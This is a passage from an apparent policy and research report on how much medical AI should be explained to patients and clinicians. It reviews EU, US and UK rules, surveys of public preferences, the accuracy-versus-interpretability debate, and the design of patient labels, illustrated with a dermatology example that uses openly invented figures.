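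A third set of American rules concerns health records software. The federal health IT office certifies these products, and hospitals have strong financial reasons to use certified ones. A rule adopted in 2024 required developers that supply predictive tools with certified software to give users access to 31 items of information about each tool, starting in January 2025. The items include the tool's purpose, its training data, how the developer addressed fairness, and how well the tool performed in testing. They describe the tool in general and do not explain its prediction for a particular patient.

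In December 2025 the office proposed removing these requirements as part of wider cuts to its certification rules. Without them, hospitals and clinics would have to negotiate with each supplier for the same information, which is probably easier for a large hospital system than for a small clinic.

### Guidance and device rules in the United Kingdom

The most detailed official advice on explaining AI to the people it affects is British. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published it in May 2020, after the two citizens' juries. It distinguishes six types of explanation:

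- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language
- responsibility: who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: which data the organisation used, and how
- fairness: what it did to avoid bias
- safety and performance: how it made the system accurate and reliable
- impact: how the decision may affect the person and society

The guidance advises organisations to choose among these based on the setting, the urgency of the decision, its possible effects and the audience. In an emergency, for instance, evidence that a system is safe may be more useful than a long account of its reasoning. This reflects the jurors' view that how much an explanation matters depends on the context. The guidance is not a statutory code, and departing from it does not in itself break the law.

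The binding rules are in the UK's version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its limits on fully automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can make such decisions more freely if they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain more tightly restricted, so the change matters less for medicine than for areas such as lending. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

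The MHRA regulates medical devices in the UK. Manufacturers must show that their devices are safe and perform as intended, but the device regulations do not specifically require them to explain an AI system's output. In 2022 the agency announced work on interpretability, called "Project Glass Box", and later helped write the 2024 transparency principles. A national commission set up in 2025 is advising the MHRA on a new framework for AI in health care.

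The UK might not diverge much from the EU. UK government officials judge in the *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* that the Commission's proposals would broadly bring EU device law closer to current policy in Great Britain. Their assessment covers the whole package, not just its treatment of AI.

### Legal duties and what the public wants

Respondents in Denmark and Singapore gave the most weight to having a doctor take responsibility, but AI rules address this preference least directly. The AI Act requires that someone can override a high-risk system, and the GDPR lets people ask for human intervention. Neither law guarantees that a physician will be responsible for the result. That depends mainly on professional rules and liability law.

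Rules on bias and performance are more developed, at least as written. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct harmful bias, and Article 13 requires them to give users accuracy figures. Device law in all three jurisdictions has separate requirements for proving that a system works.

In the table, "yes" means a rule or guidance document addresses a wish directly, and "partly" means it does so only indirectly or under certain conditions. "Use and testing" means disclosing that AI was used and how its makers tested it.

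| Rule or guidance | For whom, and from when | Kind of explanation | Responsible doctor | Explanation | Bias testing | Proven performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | Hospitals and clinicians; August 2028 for medical devices | Use and testing; factors or model logic where applicable | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by Annex III uses; formally August 2026, perhaps December 2027 in practice | Use of AI; main reasons for the decision | No | Yes | No | No |
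| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to solely automated decisions; May 2018 | Use of AI; factors in the individual case | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| FDA test for decision support | Clinicians, as a condition of exemption; revised guidance January 2026 | Medical reasons; model logic in outline; testing | Partly | Yes, for clinicians | No | Partly |
| US, Canadian and UK transparency principles | Professionals and patients; June 2024, not binding | Use and testing; model logic when available | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
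| US health IT rule | Users of certified software; January 2025, repeal proposed | Use and testing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ICO and Turing guidance | People affected by AI decisions; May 2020, not binding | All four, depending on context | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

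## Whether public preferences justify a duty to explain

Public preferences give lawmakers a reason to ensure patients can get some explanation when AI affects their care. They do not justify requiring every medical AI system to be traceable from input to output, because many people would give up that kind of explanation for a more accurate diagnosis. A rule that most people want could also leave patients worse off, so surveys alone are not enough to justify a duty to explain.

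### Why preferences should count

Ploug and colleagues give two reasons for considering preferences. One is respect for autonomy, which favours policies that let people protect and pursue their own interests. The other is representative democracy, in which decision-makers should represent the people's interests and therefore need to know what people want. Ploug and colleagues concede that preferences cannot decide policy alone, because ethical, legal, professional and political concerns also matter.

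Autonomy and democratic representation can favour different rules. Autonomy belongs to each patient, so it supports a right to an explanation, which each patient can use or ignore, even if few want it. Democratic representation gives more weight to what the majority prefers. The two rarely conflict if a hospital can explain a result without changing its software, because patients who don't care about explanations lose little when others get one. They conflict much more if the hospital has to buy a less accurate system to provide explanations, because all its patients then face a higher risk of errors.

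One objection is that preferences about unfamiliar technology are unstable. Ploug and colleagues expect most Danes to know little about medical AI, so their answers may reflect general attitudes to new technology. They recommend tracking changes in opinion and adjusting policy, but lawmakers still have to decide now. Answers also depend on the question: in Nussberger and colleagues' studies, people rated explanation as important but tended to favour accuracy when they had to choose between the two. Surveys are therefore a weak basis for fixing in law how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. They give better support for broad wishes such as keeping a doctor responsible, which people have expressed in several countries and kinds of study.

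A majority may also overlook those who most need protection. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, cite a study of a racially biased algorithm widely used in health care. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients whom such a system serves well have little reason to want it examined, and they may make up most of a survey's respondents. However, explaining individual results would probably not have exposed this bias, because finding it requires comparing many patients.

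Finally, people may want explanations that do not help them. In experiments, explanations have often increased trust without improving decisions, and some have made wrong advice more convincing. But Ploug and colleagues list benefits that those experiments did not measure. An explanation may help patients cope with a life-changing diagnosis, protect themselves against discrimination or hold powerful institutions accountable. A misleading explanation could still comfort a patient, but it would not provide the other two benefits.

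### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a general requirement for explainable medical AI is unfounded. The argument has three premises:

- Doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
- When knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than theory. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies in the belief that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong.
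- Less accurate systems expose patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. He argues that regulators should instead restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

The third premise matters only where interpretable models are less accurate, which is not always the case. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

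The comparison with drugs is also incomplete. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) consider the comparison a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque AI, but point out that interpretable systems could still have advantages that make them preferable. Aspirin relieves pain even if the doctor does not understand how it works, but a diagnosis helps only if someone believes it and acts on it. Drug trials usually measure patient outcomes, whereas many tests of AI measure only accuracy. London's proposal partly addresses this by including trials that measure clinically important outcomes.

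One of London's own examples shows a limit of testing. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have sent asthma patients home.

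London's answer is to use the model only to predict deaths under standard care, the task it has passed tests for. But the network would have passed a test of accuracy on past records, so such a test would not have revealed the danger. Someone had to notice what the model had learned about asthma, which is easier with an interpretable model.

Gerdes (2025) warns that putting accuracy before explanation could lead to "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows a recommendation without understanding it and the patient then follows the doctor. That would be a real loss of control, although patients already accept many laboratory results that neither they nor their doctors could explain in detail.

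### The combined result of doctors and AI

Hatherley and colleagues start from the premise that accuracy benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with a system's output, and doctors may reject systems they do not understand. They cite research showing that people most often reject an algorithm's output when they are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, or find it opaque. A less accurate but interpretable system could therefore lead to better health, so always preferring accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice.

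A simple calculation shows when this could happen. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in a share d of cases, the AI is right in a share a, and the doctor adopts the AI's answer in a share f. If the doctor is no more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones, their combined accuracy is

d + f(a − d)

A doctor who is right 80% of the time, and who follows a 95% accurate black box in only half of all cases, would be right in 87.5% of cases overall. With an interpretable system that is 90% accurate and that the doctor follows in nine cases out of ten, the same doctor would be right in 89%.

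The argument therefore holds only if explanations change doctors' behaviour a great deal, and there is little evidence that they do. In Chanda and colleagues' first melanoma experiment, explanations raised agreement with the AI only from 77.1% to 79.5%. If those were the values of f, an interpretable system would lose its advantage if it were even half a percentage point less accurate than the black box. This is a rough guide, because clinicians would have reached many of the same diagnoses without the AI.

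The formula leaves out the possibility that explanations also help doctors reject wrong answers. Grote and Buchholz are cautiously sceptical that a doctor with an interpretable model will outperform a doctor with a more accurate opaque one. They describe experiments in which interpretable models did not help people make better decisions or correct the model's mistakes. But they warn against relying heavily on these results, because the participants were typically not experts and were new to the models.

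In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that even very accurate AI benefits patients. The Swedish screening trial has since found that radiologists detect more cancers with AI support. This weakens that part of their case but does not show that explanations are unnecessary.

They also argue that designers have a reason to choose interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice, because an accurate system helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. This is a practical reason to explain AI to doctors, but it does not give patients a right to an explanation. It would no longer apply if doctors became willing to use black boxes.

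### Whether explanations can justify single decisions

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to a duty to explain. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to produce the trust, transparency and reduction in bias that supporters hope for. They recommend thorough validation instead, using both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere.

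Hatherley and colleagues, who defend interpretable models, share some of these doubts about post-hoc explanations. Suppose software produces a heat map of a breast scan, highlighting the parts that led it to classify the patient as high-risk. A doctor who disagrees with the classification has little reason to change their mind, even if the highlighted parts seem relevant. An explanation describes how a system reached a judgement, whereas a justification gives reasons to think the judgement is right. Patients and doctors often want a justification, which a heat map does not provide.

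Others defend these methods. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help people understand how a black box behaves, make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also reply to the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

The two sides may be right about different tasks. An approximate explanation can help a developer find a fault that recurs in hundreds of cases, yet be too unreliable to settle whether one patient has cancer. Validation cannot settle that either, because knowing that a system is right for 95 patients in 100 does not identify the five who received a wrong answer.

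Ghassemi and colleagues' argument counts most against a right to have each result explained, because they consider current explanation methods weakest for individual patients. It applies less to interpretable models, which need no separate explanation method, and it could become outdated as methods improve.

### Information for contesting a diagnosis

Ploug and Holm start from what patients might need an explanation for. They argue that people have a right to privacy and a right to protect themselves against harm and discrimination, so patients should be able to contest a diagnosis that involved AI. Because merely being allowed to disagree is of little use, patients need enough information to contest the diagnosis effectively. Ploug and Holm list 13 items of such information in four groups.

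| What a patient might contest | Information the patient would need |
|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Types of data; where they came from |
| Bias | Training data; who labelled them; tests for bias |
| Performance | How well the system performs; how its makers tested it; key inputs behind the diagnosis; alternative diagnoses and their probabilities; what would lead to a reconsideration |
| Division of labour | What the AI did; what health professionals did; who is responsible |

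Doctors would have to tell patients whenever they had used advice from AI. Developers and hospitals would have to be able to supply the rest of this list if a patient contested the diagnosis. Ploug and Holm would set similar requirements for human doctors, adapted to how doctors learn and work, so they do not hold AI to a double standard.

They argue that these requirements do not reduce performance, because nobody has to follow every step of the model's calculation. This is convincing for most of the requirements. A hospital can state who is responsible, or how developers tested for bias, whatever kind of model it uses. Stating the key inputs behind a diagnosis is harder. For a black box, someone has to identify them with a post-hoc method, so Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts apply here too. A patient who contests a diagnosis using an unfaithful list of inputs could be arguing about the wrong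 factor.

Ploug and Holm (2025) acknowledge a similar problem in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, arguing that current explanation methods leave many reasonable questions from patients unanswered. A patient may want to know how certain a diagnosis is, why it is not the condition they expected, or whether something has gone wrong. Doctors usually reach a diagnosis by comparing possible causes, so they can say why they rejected the alternatives. Most AI systems do not explicitly make this comparison.

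Ploug and Holm's examples of likely questions also show that patients may ask little about the model. Of 11 questions that require no technical knowledge, only one is a direct request for an explanation of the AI's advice. Others concern the doctor's reasons, the system's accuracy, the source of its data and its developer's conflicts of interest. The philosophers devised these questions, so the list illustrates their argument but is not evidence of what patients ask.

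General information about a system is sometimes enough to reveal a mistake. In one of Ploug and Holm's examples, a patient learns that the system relies on a feature that a particular test measures, but knows that they never had the test. The patient can question the diagnosis without understanding the calculation. Ploug and Holm add that contesting a diagnosis may sometimes require a right to a second opinion, which no explanation can replace.

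### Three possible rules

Lawmakers could take three approaches, but none fits all the evidence. They could give everyone a right to an explanation, vary the duty to explain by domain and stakes, or require hospitals to disclose how a model was tested and who is responsible for it instead of how it works.

| Rule | Findings in favour | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| Universal right to an explanation | 70.2% of hospital patients in 43 countries preferred an explainable system; explanation outweighed performance in Denmark and Singapore | 86% to 92% of UK jurors chose the unexplained system for medical uses, and none wanted explanations in every context |
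| Duty that varies by domain and stakes | Jurors' support for the unexplained system ranged from 92% for kidney matching to 22% for criminal justice | Preferences also conflict within medicine: German skin cancer patients ranked explainability above accuracy |
| Duty to disclose testing and responsibility | Responsibility ranked first and bias testing third in Denmark and Singapore; evidence from a trial made German patients less likely to rule out an unexplained system | Explanation ranked second in Denmark and Singapore; 41.6% of German patients ruled out a system that neither they nor their doctor could trace |

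van der Veer and colleagues argue against a universal right. They write that a categorical rule may go against both citizens' preferences and their best interests, particularly when nobody can explain an advanced system well without making it less accurate. This objection is strong if "explanation" means a traceable model. It is much weaker if a medical reason from a doctor is enough, because a doctor can often give one whatever software the hospital uses. Danish respondents, who compared AI with a physician's explanation, may have wanted no more than that.

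A vague universal right to explanation could also reassure the public while doing little for patients, if the explanations were too general to act on. In *The Right to Explanation in AI*, Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati (2025) examine Quebec's recent Law 5 on health information and write that legislators have relied on the right to explanation to ease fears about AI.

Van der Veer and colleagues suggest setting separate rules for each domain. The jurors' votes support treating medicine differently from recruitment or criminal justice, although 36 people are a small basis for legislation. Ploug and Holm offer a principle that could justify the difference. Medical decisions should serve the patient, whereas courts and lenders also weigh the interests of society or a company, so people may need stronger protection in legal and lending decisions.

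By the same reasoning, patients might need more explanation when a hospital allocates scarce organs than when it makes a diagnosis, although the jurors did not vote that way.

The stakes of a decision are a poor guide to whether an explanation should be compulsory. In Nussberger and colleagues' experiments, people favoured accuracy over explanation more strongly when more was at stake. A law that required explainable models only for the most serious decisions would therefore apply where people seem least willing to give up accuracy. This does not count against stricter testing or oversight for serious decisions.

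The Danish and Singaporean surveys are better evidence for requiring testing and a responsible doctor than for requiring that patients be told about them. Responsibility, testing for discrimination and performance together account for about 68% of the weight in the Danish survey and 56% in Singapore, compared with about 27% and 28% for explanation. But respondents were choosing systems that someone had tested and for which a doctor was responsible, not choosing whether to be told about this. A leaflet stating that nobody had tested the software for bias would meet a duty to disclose without giving respondents the testing they preferred.

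Ploug and colleagues recommend all of these, including information about the key factors behind a decision. This closely matches Ploug and Holm's theory of contestability, but the match is only partly independent support, because both men also worked on the Danish survey and helped choose its attributes.

The evidence best supports a combination of rules. Every system would need proof of performance, tests for bias and a responsible professional. Patients could ask a doctor for the medical reason for a decision, and would get a fuller account when software helps to deny them a service. Lawmakers would require a traceable model only if it performed about as well as the alternatives or if the public clearly accepted its extra errors.

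### Recent proposals for patient rights

Several recent proposals go beyond giving patients information. The Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* describes a commentary in its journal arguing that the EU's risk-based rules do not adequately address inaccuracy, opacity and bias. The commentary warns that patients could be overtreated or undertreated and that some groups could face discrimination.

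*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* proposes that patients should be able to decline AI where legally and clinically feasible, question a recommendation and get a human review. It cautions that refusing AI means little without a reasonable alternative, and that the clinician must be able to understand, change or reverse a decision. Most patients in the 43-country survey wanted a doctor to have the final say, so this proposal has broader public support than a right to see the model's logic.

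A right to refuse is harder to apply when AI is part of a hospital's basic systems. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, a paper on language models, argues that refusal is most justified when AI threatens privacy, human oversight or fair treatment. It finds less reason for requiring hospitals to keep separate staff and systems for patients who object.

Even a duty to tell patients that AI was used is controversial. In the focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists often agreed that patients should know, especially when AI contributes to a diagnosis or treatment plan. Physicians worried that disclosure could overwhelm patients and add paperwork, and one bioinformatician compared it to asking a patient's permission for each type of suture. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, a 2025 interview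 study, some patients expected a clear account of how AI works and its risks, while others thought consent unnecessary if the results were sound.

Disclosure can be brief. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes a sentence saying that AI will assist and that a human remains responsible, followed by a 30-second summary of the system's purpose and limits. Patients could read a fuller explanation if they wished. The whole conversation should take 60 to 90 seconds, including a check that the patient has understood.

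How much explanation patients need may also depend on whether a doctor is involved. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews arguments for and against a duty to explain. Opponents point out that informed consent has always required patients to know a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. Supporters reply that doctors show respect for patients by treating them as people who can understand what affects them. Blackman's review finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

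All these rights depend on patients being able to use them. In *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming article summarised by Bar-Ilan University, Tamar Tavory and a co-author object that AI regulation treats patients mainly as independent people who receive notice and exercise rights. Many patients are anxious, confused or dependent on a doctor's judgement. Someone who has just had a stroke cannot study 13 items of information and contest the system's reading of a scan, so the hospital has to check the system before using it on that patient.

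## What the findings mean for product design

Companies and hospitals that use medical AI must decide what to tell patients about it. In the experiment closest to such a decision, patients trusted a device more if its label mentioned regulatory approval, high accuracy, clinician oversight and the device's advantage over usual care. The experiment supports putting these four things first, but it does not show how much an explanation of the AI's reasoning would add, because no label included one.

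### Labels for a heart monitor

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu et al.) reports two experiments with 340 American patients. The patients imagined that a clinician had recommended a smartwatch and phone app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots.

In the first experiment, patients compared 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. Eight pieces of information varied between labels, each with two versions. The table shows by how many percentage points the second version raised the probability of choosing a device.

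| Information | Versions compared | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Absent; present | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Performance | Low; high | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Clinician's oversight | Absent; present | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care | Absent; present | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data privacy | Patients can opt out; patients must opt in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Expert endorsement | Absent; present | 7.3 | 9.0 |
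| Validation | Internal; external | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety management | Reactive audits; proactive audits | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |

Performance and a clinician's involvement also had the largest effects in Bracic and colleagues' survey about a rash.

The low figures for privacy and safety are easy to misread, because every label covered both subjects. Patients compared two ways of handling data or faults, whereas for approval they compared some information with none. A patient who cared little which kind of audit was used might still have objected to a label that left out safety.

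Another American study suggests that a label should cover privacy. *Building Trust* (Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same five Michigan events that Ryan and colleagues analysed. Each of the 159 participants had 21 points to divide among ten kinds of information. Privacy came first with 500 points, followed by whether the tool works for all groups of patients (439) and whether it meets standards for safety and effectiveness (432). If everyone used all their points, privacy received 15% of the total, whereas an even split would have given it 10%. Many participants put less emphasis on safety because they assumed that someone would check it before hospitals used the tool.

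In Zhu and colleagues' second experiment, each patient rated four labels one at a time. Patients called the label easy to read in 87% of the ratings, but too mentally demanding in 27%. These figures probably understate how difficult the labels would be for hospital patients in general, because 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers also did not test whether patients understood the labels.

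### Why the labels left out the model's reasoning

The eight elements came from a literature review and three qualitative studies with patients and clinicians. The review, *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care* (Mooghali, Stroud and colleagues, 2024), analysed 145 articles and identified lack of transparency as one of the main barriers to trust. Seventeen articles discussed problems with informed consent, which arose mainly because patients and clinicians could not interpret the tools or had too little information about them. The literature behind the list therefore included concerns about opaque models.

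In the qualitative study *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025), 42 patients in online focus groups wanted to know a tool's purpose, manufacturer, training data, accuracy, limits and cost, and who oversees it. In addition, 74% considered it important for their clinicians to explain how they had used an AI result to reach a decision, which a printed label cannot do.

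A label describes a device before anyone uses it, so it cannot contain the reasons for one patient's result. The experiment therefore cannot show how such reasons rank against performance or oversight. The National Health Council, an American association of patient organisations, does want labels to describe how the technology works, its limits and when human oversight is advisable.

The focus groups also took place in late 2022, before most people had used a chatbot that gives reasons for its answers. Patients who now ask chatbots for explanations every day may expect more explanation from medical AI.

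### What to show patients and clinicians

Designers can avoid a long label by arranging the information in layers. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 patients clickable labels for two heart-related tools. The first screen briefly covered the tool's purpose, accuracy and regulatory status, and whether the patient's clinician recommended it. Buttons led to seven more screens, one of which had a "read more" button for technical measures such as the AUC.

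Most patients liked the labels, and several valued the screen about limitations for its honesty. But one found the label "too much reading for a patient", and she and another participant preferred to hear the information from a clinician. Participants in Michigan also worried about length, and pointed out that some patients never open their hospital's online portal.

Even a short label may go unread. *Parents' subjective understanding, use, reasons for non-use and perceived effectiveness*, a German study of food labels, asked parents why they did not use labels they said they understood. Lack of interest was the most common reason for all three types of label (40% to 53%), while at most 17% said they had no time. People may pay more attention to a notice about their own diagnosis, but a clinician should still say the main points aloud.

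These findings suggest that the first screen should give every patient a few sentences about what the AI does, who makes the decision, how often errors occur, whether a regulator has approved the system, what happens to their data and who can answer their questions. If the system works less well for some groups, the first screen should include this too, since equal performance ranked second in Michigan. Details of the training data and test results can go on a second screen.

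The first layer should also state what patients have to do themselves. One participant in Yoo and colleagues' study had worn a heart monitor for ten days and pressed a button whenever their heartbeat felt irregular. Nobody had told them that the device recorded every irregular rhythm automatically, so they worried about missing a dangerous one.

Clinicians need different information. *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a "Model Facts" label designed to help clinicians judge when and how to use a model's output, and when not to. According to an American Heart Association statement summarised by Healio (2024), clinicians may not need to understand a complex model's architecture if its regulatory label is adequate. But *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from a European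 research network, warns that clinicians cannot rely on labels to guarantee quality and need training to do their own checks.

### How to state performance

A single accuracy percentage can mislead patients even if it is correct. One of Yoo and colleagues' labels gave the accuracy of a watch that detects atrial fibrillation as 84%, or 84 correct predictions out of 100. This figure was the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, so it does not show how many episodes the watch misses. Several patients asked about missed episodes and false alarms, and one asked what happens when the AI is wrong.

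The share of correct alerts also depends on how common a disease is. Suppose software for photos of moles has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, it finds 45 of them and gives 190 false alarms, so

share of alerts that are correct = 45 / (45 + 190) = 19%

In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, the same software finds 180 of them and gives 160 false alarms, which raises the share of correct alerts to 53%. One of Yoo and colleagues' participants said she would probably not trust a system that was less than 75% accurate. She would probably reject this software in both clinics if the label showed the share of correct alerts, but accept it if the label showed the 90% sensitivity.

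A clearer notice would state, for every 1,000 moles checked at a comparable clinic, how many melanomas the software finds, how many it misses and how many harmless moles it flags. Zhu and colleagues' labels gave separate figures for people with and without atrial fibrillation. But information about high performance raised acceptance by 21.4 points among patients with high health literacy and only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy, so designers should check whether patients can use the figures.

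*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* proposes a scorecard that rates a system's accuracy against that of clinicians as green, yellow or red. A colour is quick to read, but it doesn't show whether the system's errors are missed cancers or false alarms, and patients disagree about which is worse.

### Making the doctor visible and letting patients object

Telling patients that a clinician oversees the AI raised acceptance by 30 percentage points among those aged 55 and over, and by 13 to 14 points among younger patients. The effect was also larger among people less familiar with AI. A notice should name the doctor and describe what they do, because "a doctor is involved" could describe someone who approves every result without checking it. If the doctor examines the patient before seeing the AI's suggestion, the notice should include this, because people in Schaffernak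 and colleagues' research trusted such doctors more.

Reassurance can also discourage patients from questioning a result. In Zhu and colleagues' second experiment, information about approval lowered the odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%, and information about oversight lowered them by 25%. Some of Yoo and colleagues' participants seemed to stop thinking about other risks once they read that a regulator had cleared the device. A notice that includes this information should therefore explain, right beside it, how to question a result.

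Patients need to be able to see and correct the data the AI used, ask the doctor for a medical reason and request a second opinion. The clinician giving the second opinion should assess the case before seeing the AI's result.

### Offering a simpler model beside a complex one

Where the data are measurements in a table, as in predicting falls, a hospital could run an interpretable model alongside a complex one. Suppose the complex model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, the simple one for 880, and both for 850. The two then disagree about 80 patients:

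complex model right, simple model wrong: 900 − 850 = 50

simple model right, complex model wrong: 880 − 850 = 30

A nurse who reviewed these 80 cases could catch up to 30 of the complex model's 100 errors. In the other 70, both models give the same wrong answer, so nothing would prompt a review.

The simple model can also give patients a result whose logic they can follow. But staff should present that result as a separate opinion, not as the complex model's reasoning.

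If the simple model performs about as well, the hospital may not need the complex one. If it is clearly less accurate, most patients would probably prefer the complex one, judging by the UK juries' votes on medical uses. Some might still want the simple one, like the skin cancer patients in Haggenmüller's survey who ruled out systems whose decisions can't be traced. A hospital that offers the choice should tell patients how many more errors the simple model makes.

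### An example: AI that reads skin images

A dermatology clinic that uses AI to assess photos of moles could choose a system like the one in Chanda and colleagues' experiments, which bases its diagnosis on features that dermatologists recognise. A simpler second model is not a realistic option for images.

The patient notice might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Software will check a photo of your mole for signs of melanoma, a serious skin cancer. Dr Weber will examine the mole first, then look at the software's result and make the decision. In a trial with 1,000 moles, 50 were melanomas. Dermatologists found 42 of them on their own and 46 with the software. Either way, they suspected melanoma in about 150 harmless moles. The trial included few people with dark skin, so we know less about how well the software works for them. The regulator has approved the software for use by dermatologists.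 We will not share your photo outside the clinic without your consent. You can ask Dr Weber to explain the result or ask another dermatologist to examine you. If the mole changes, we will want to see you again, even if the result was reassuring.

The trial figures are for dermatologists working with the software, because patients receive the combined result. They also show the software's added value, which raised trust and acceptance in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The notice does not explain how the network computes its output. A patient who wants to know why the mole looks suspicious can ask the doctor or open a second layer that shows the features the system found.

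The dermatologist's screen would contain more detail, in an order that protects their own judgement.

| Clinician's screen | Reason |
|---|---|
| A field for the doctor's own diagnosis, which they must fill in before the AI's result appears | People did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion first, and patients want the doctor to decide independently |
| The AI's result, with its error rates for this type of mole | A doctor needs to know how much weight to give the result |
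| The features behind the result, outlined on the photo | Dermatologists' accuracy rose slightly with such explanations in one of two experiments |
| A warning if the photo is blurred or the patient belongs to a group with little test data | Clinicians need to know when not to use a model |
| No written reasons from a separate language model | Such reasons need not reflect how the system reached its result, and primary care physicians did best without them |

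The outlines also need validation of their own, as *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring* cautions about explanations in general.

Finally, the clinic would keep a record of each case. It would contain:

- the photo, the software version, and the result and explanation on the screen, so that a reviewer can reconstruct what the doctor saw
- the doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing the result, which shows whether the AI changed it for better or worse
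- the name of the doctor who made the final decision, so that the patient knows who is responsible
- any objection from the patient and the clinic's reply
- later biopsy results and new diagnoses of melanoma

According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, storing explanations in such logs lets quality teams trace unusual decisions to their causes. Teams cannot do this with a label. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry group, promotes model cards, standardised summaries of a model's purpose, performance and limits. In CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption*, participants found the cards a useful starting point but also wanted information about continuous monitoring and incident response.

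Judging the software by biopsies alone would make it look better than it is. Doctors rarely remove moles that both they and the AI consider harmless, so a missed melanoma may be found only months later. The clinic therefore has to follow up patients with reassuring results too.

Before using the notice, the clinic should test it with its own patients. *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* (Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI labels need user testing and links to more detailed information. The clinic could ask patients how many melanomas the doctors missed with the software, who makes the decision and what they would do if the mole changed, since asking whether the notice is easy to read would not be enough.
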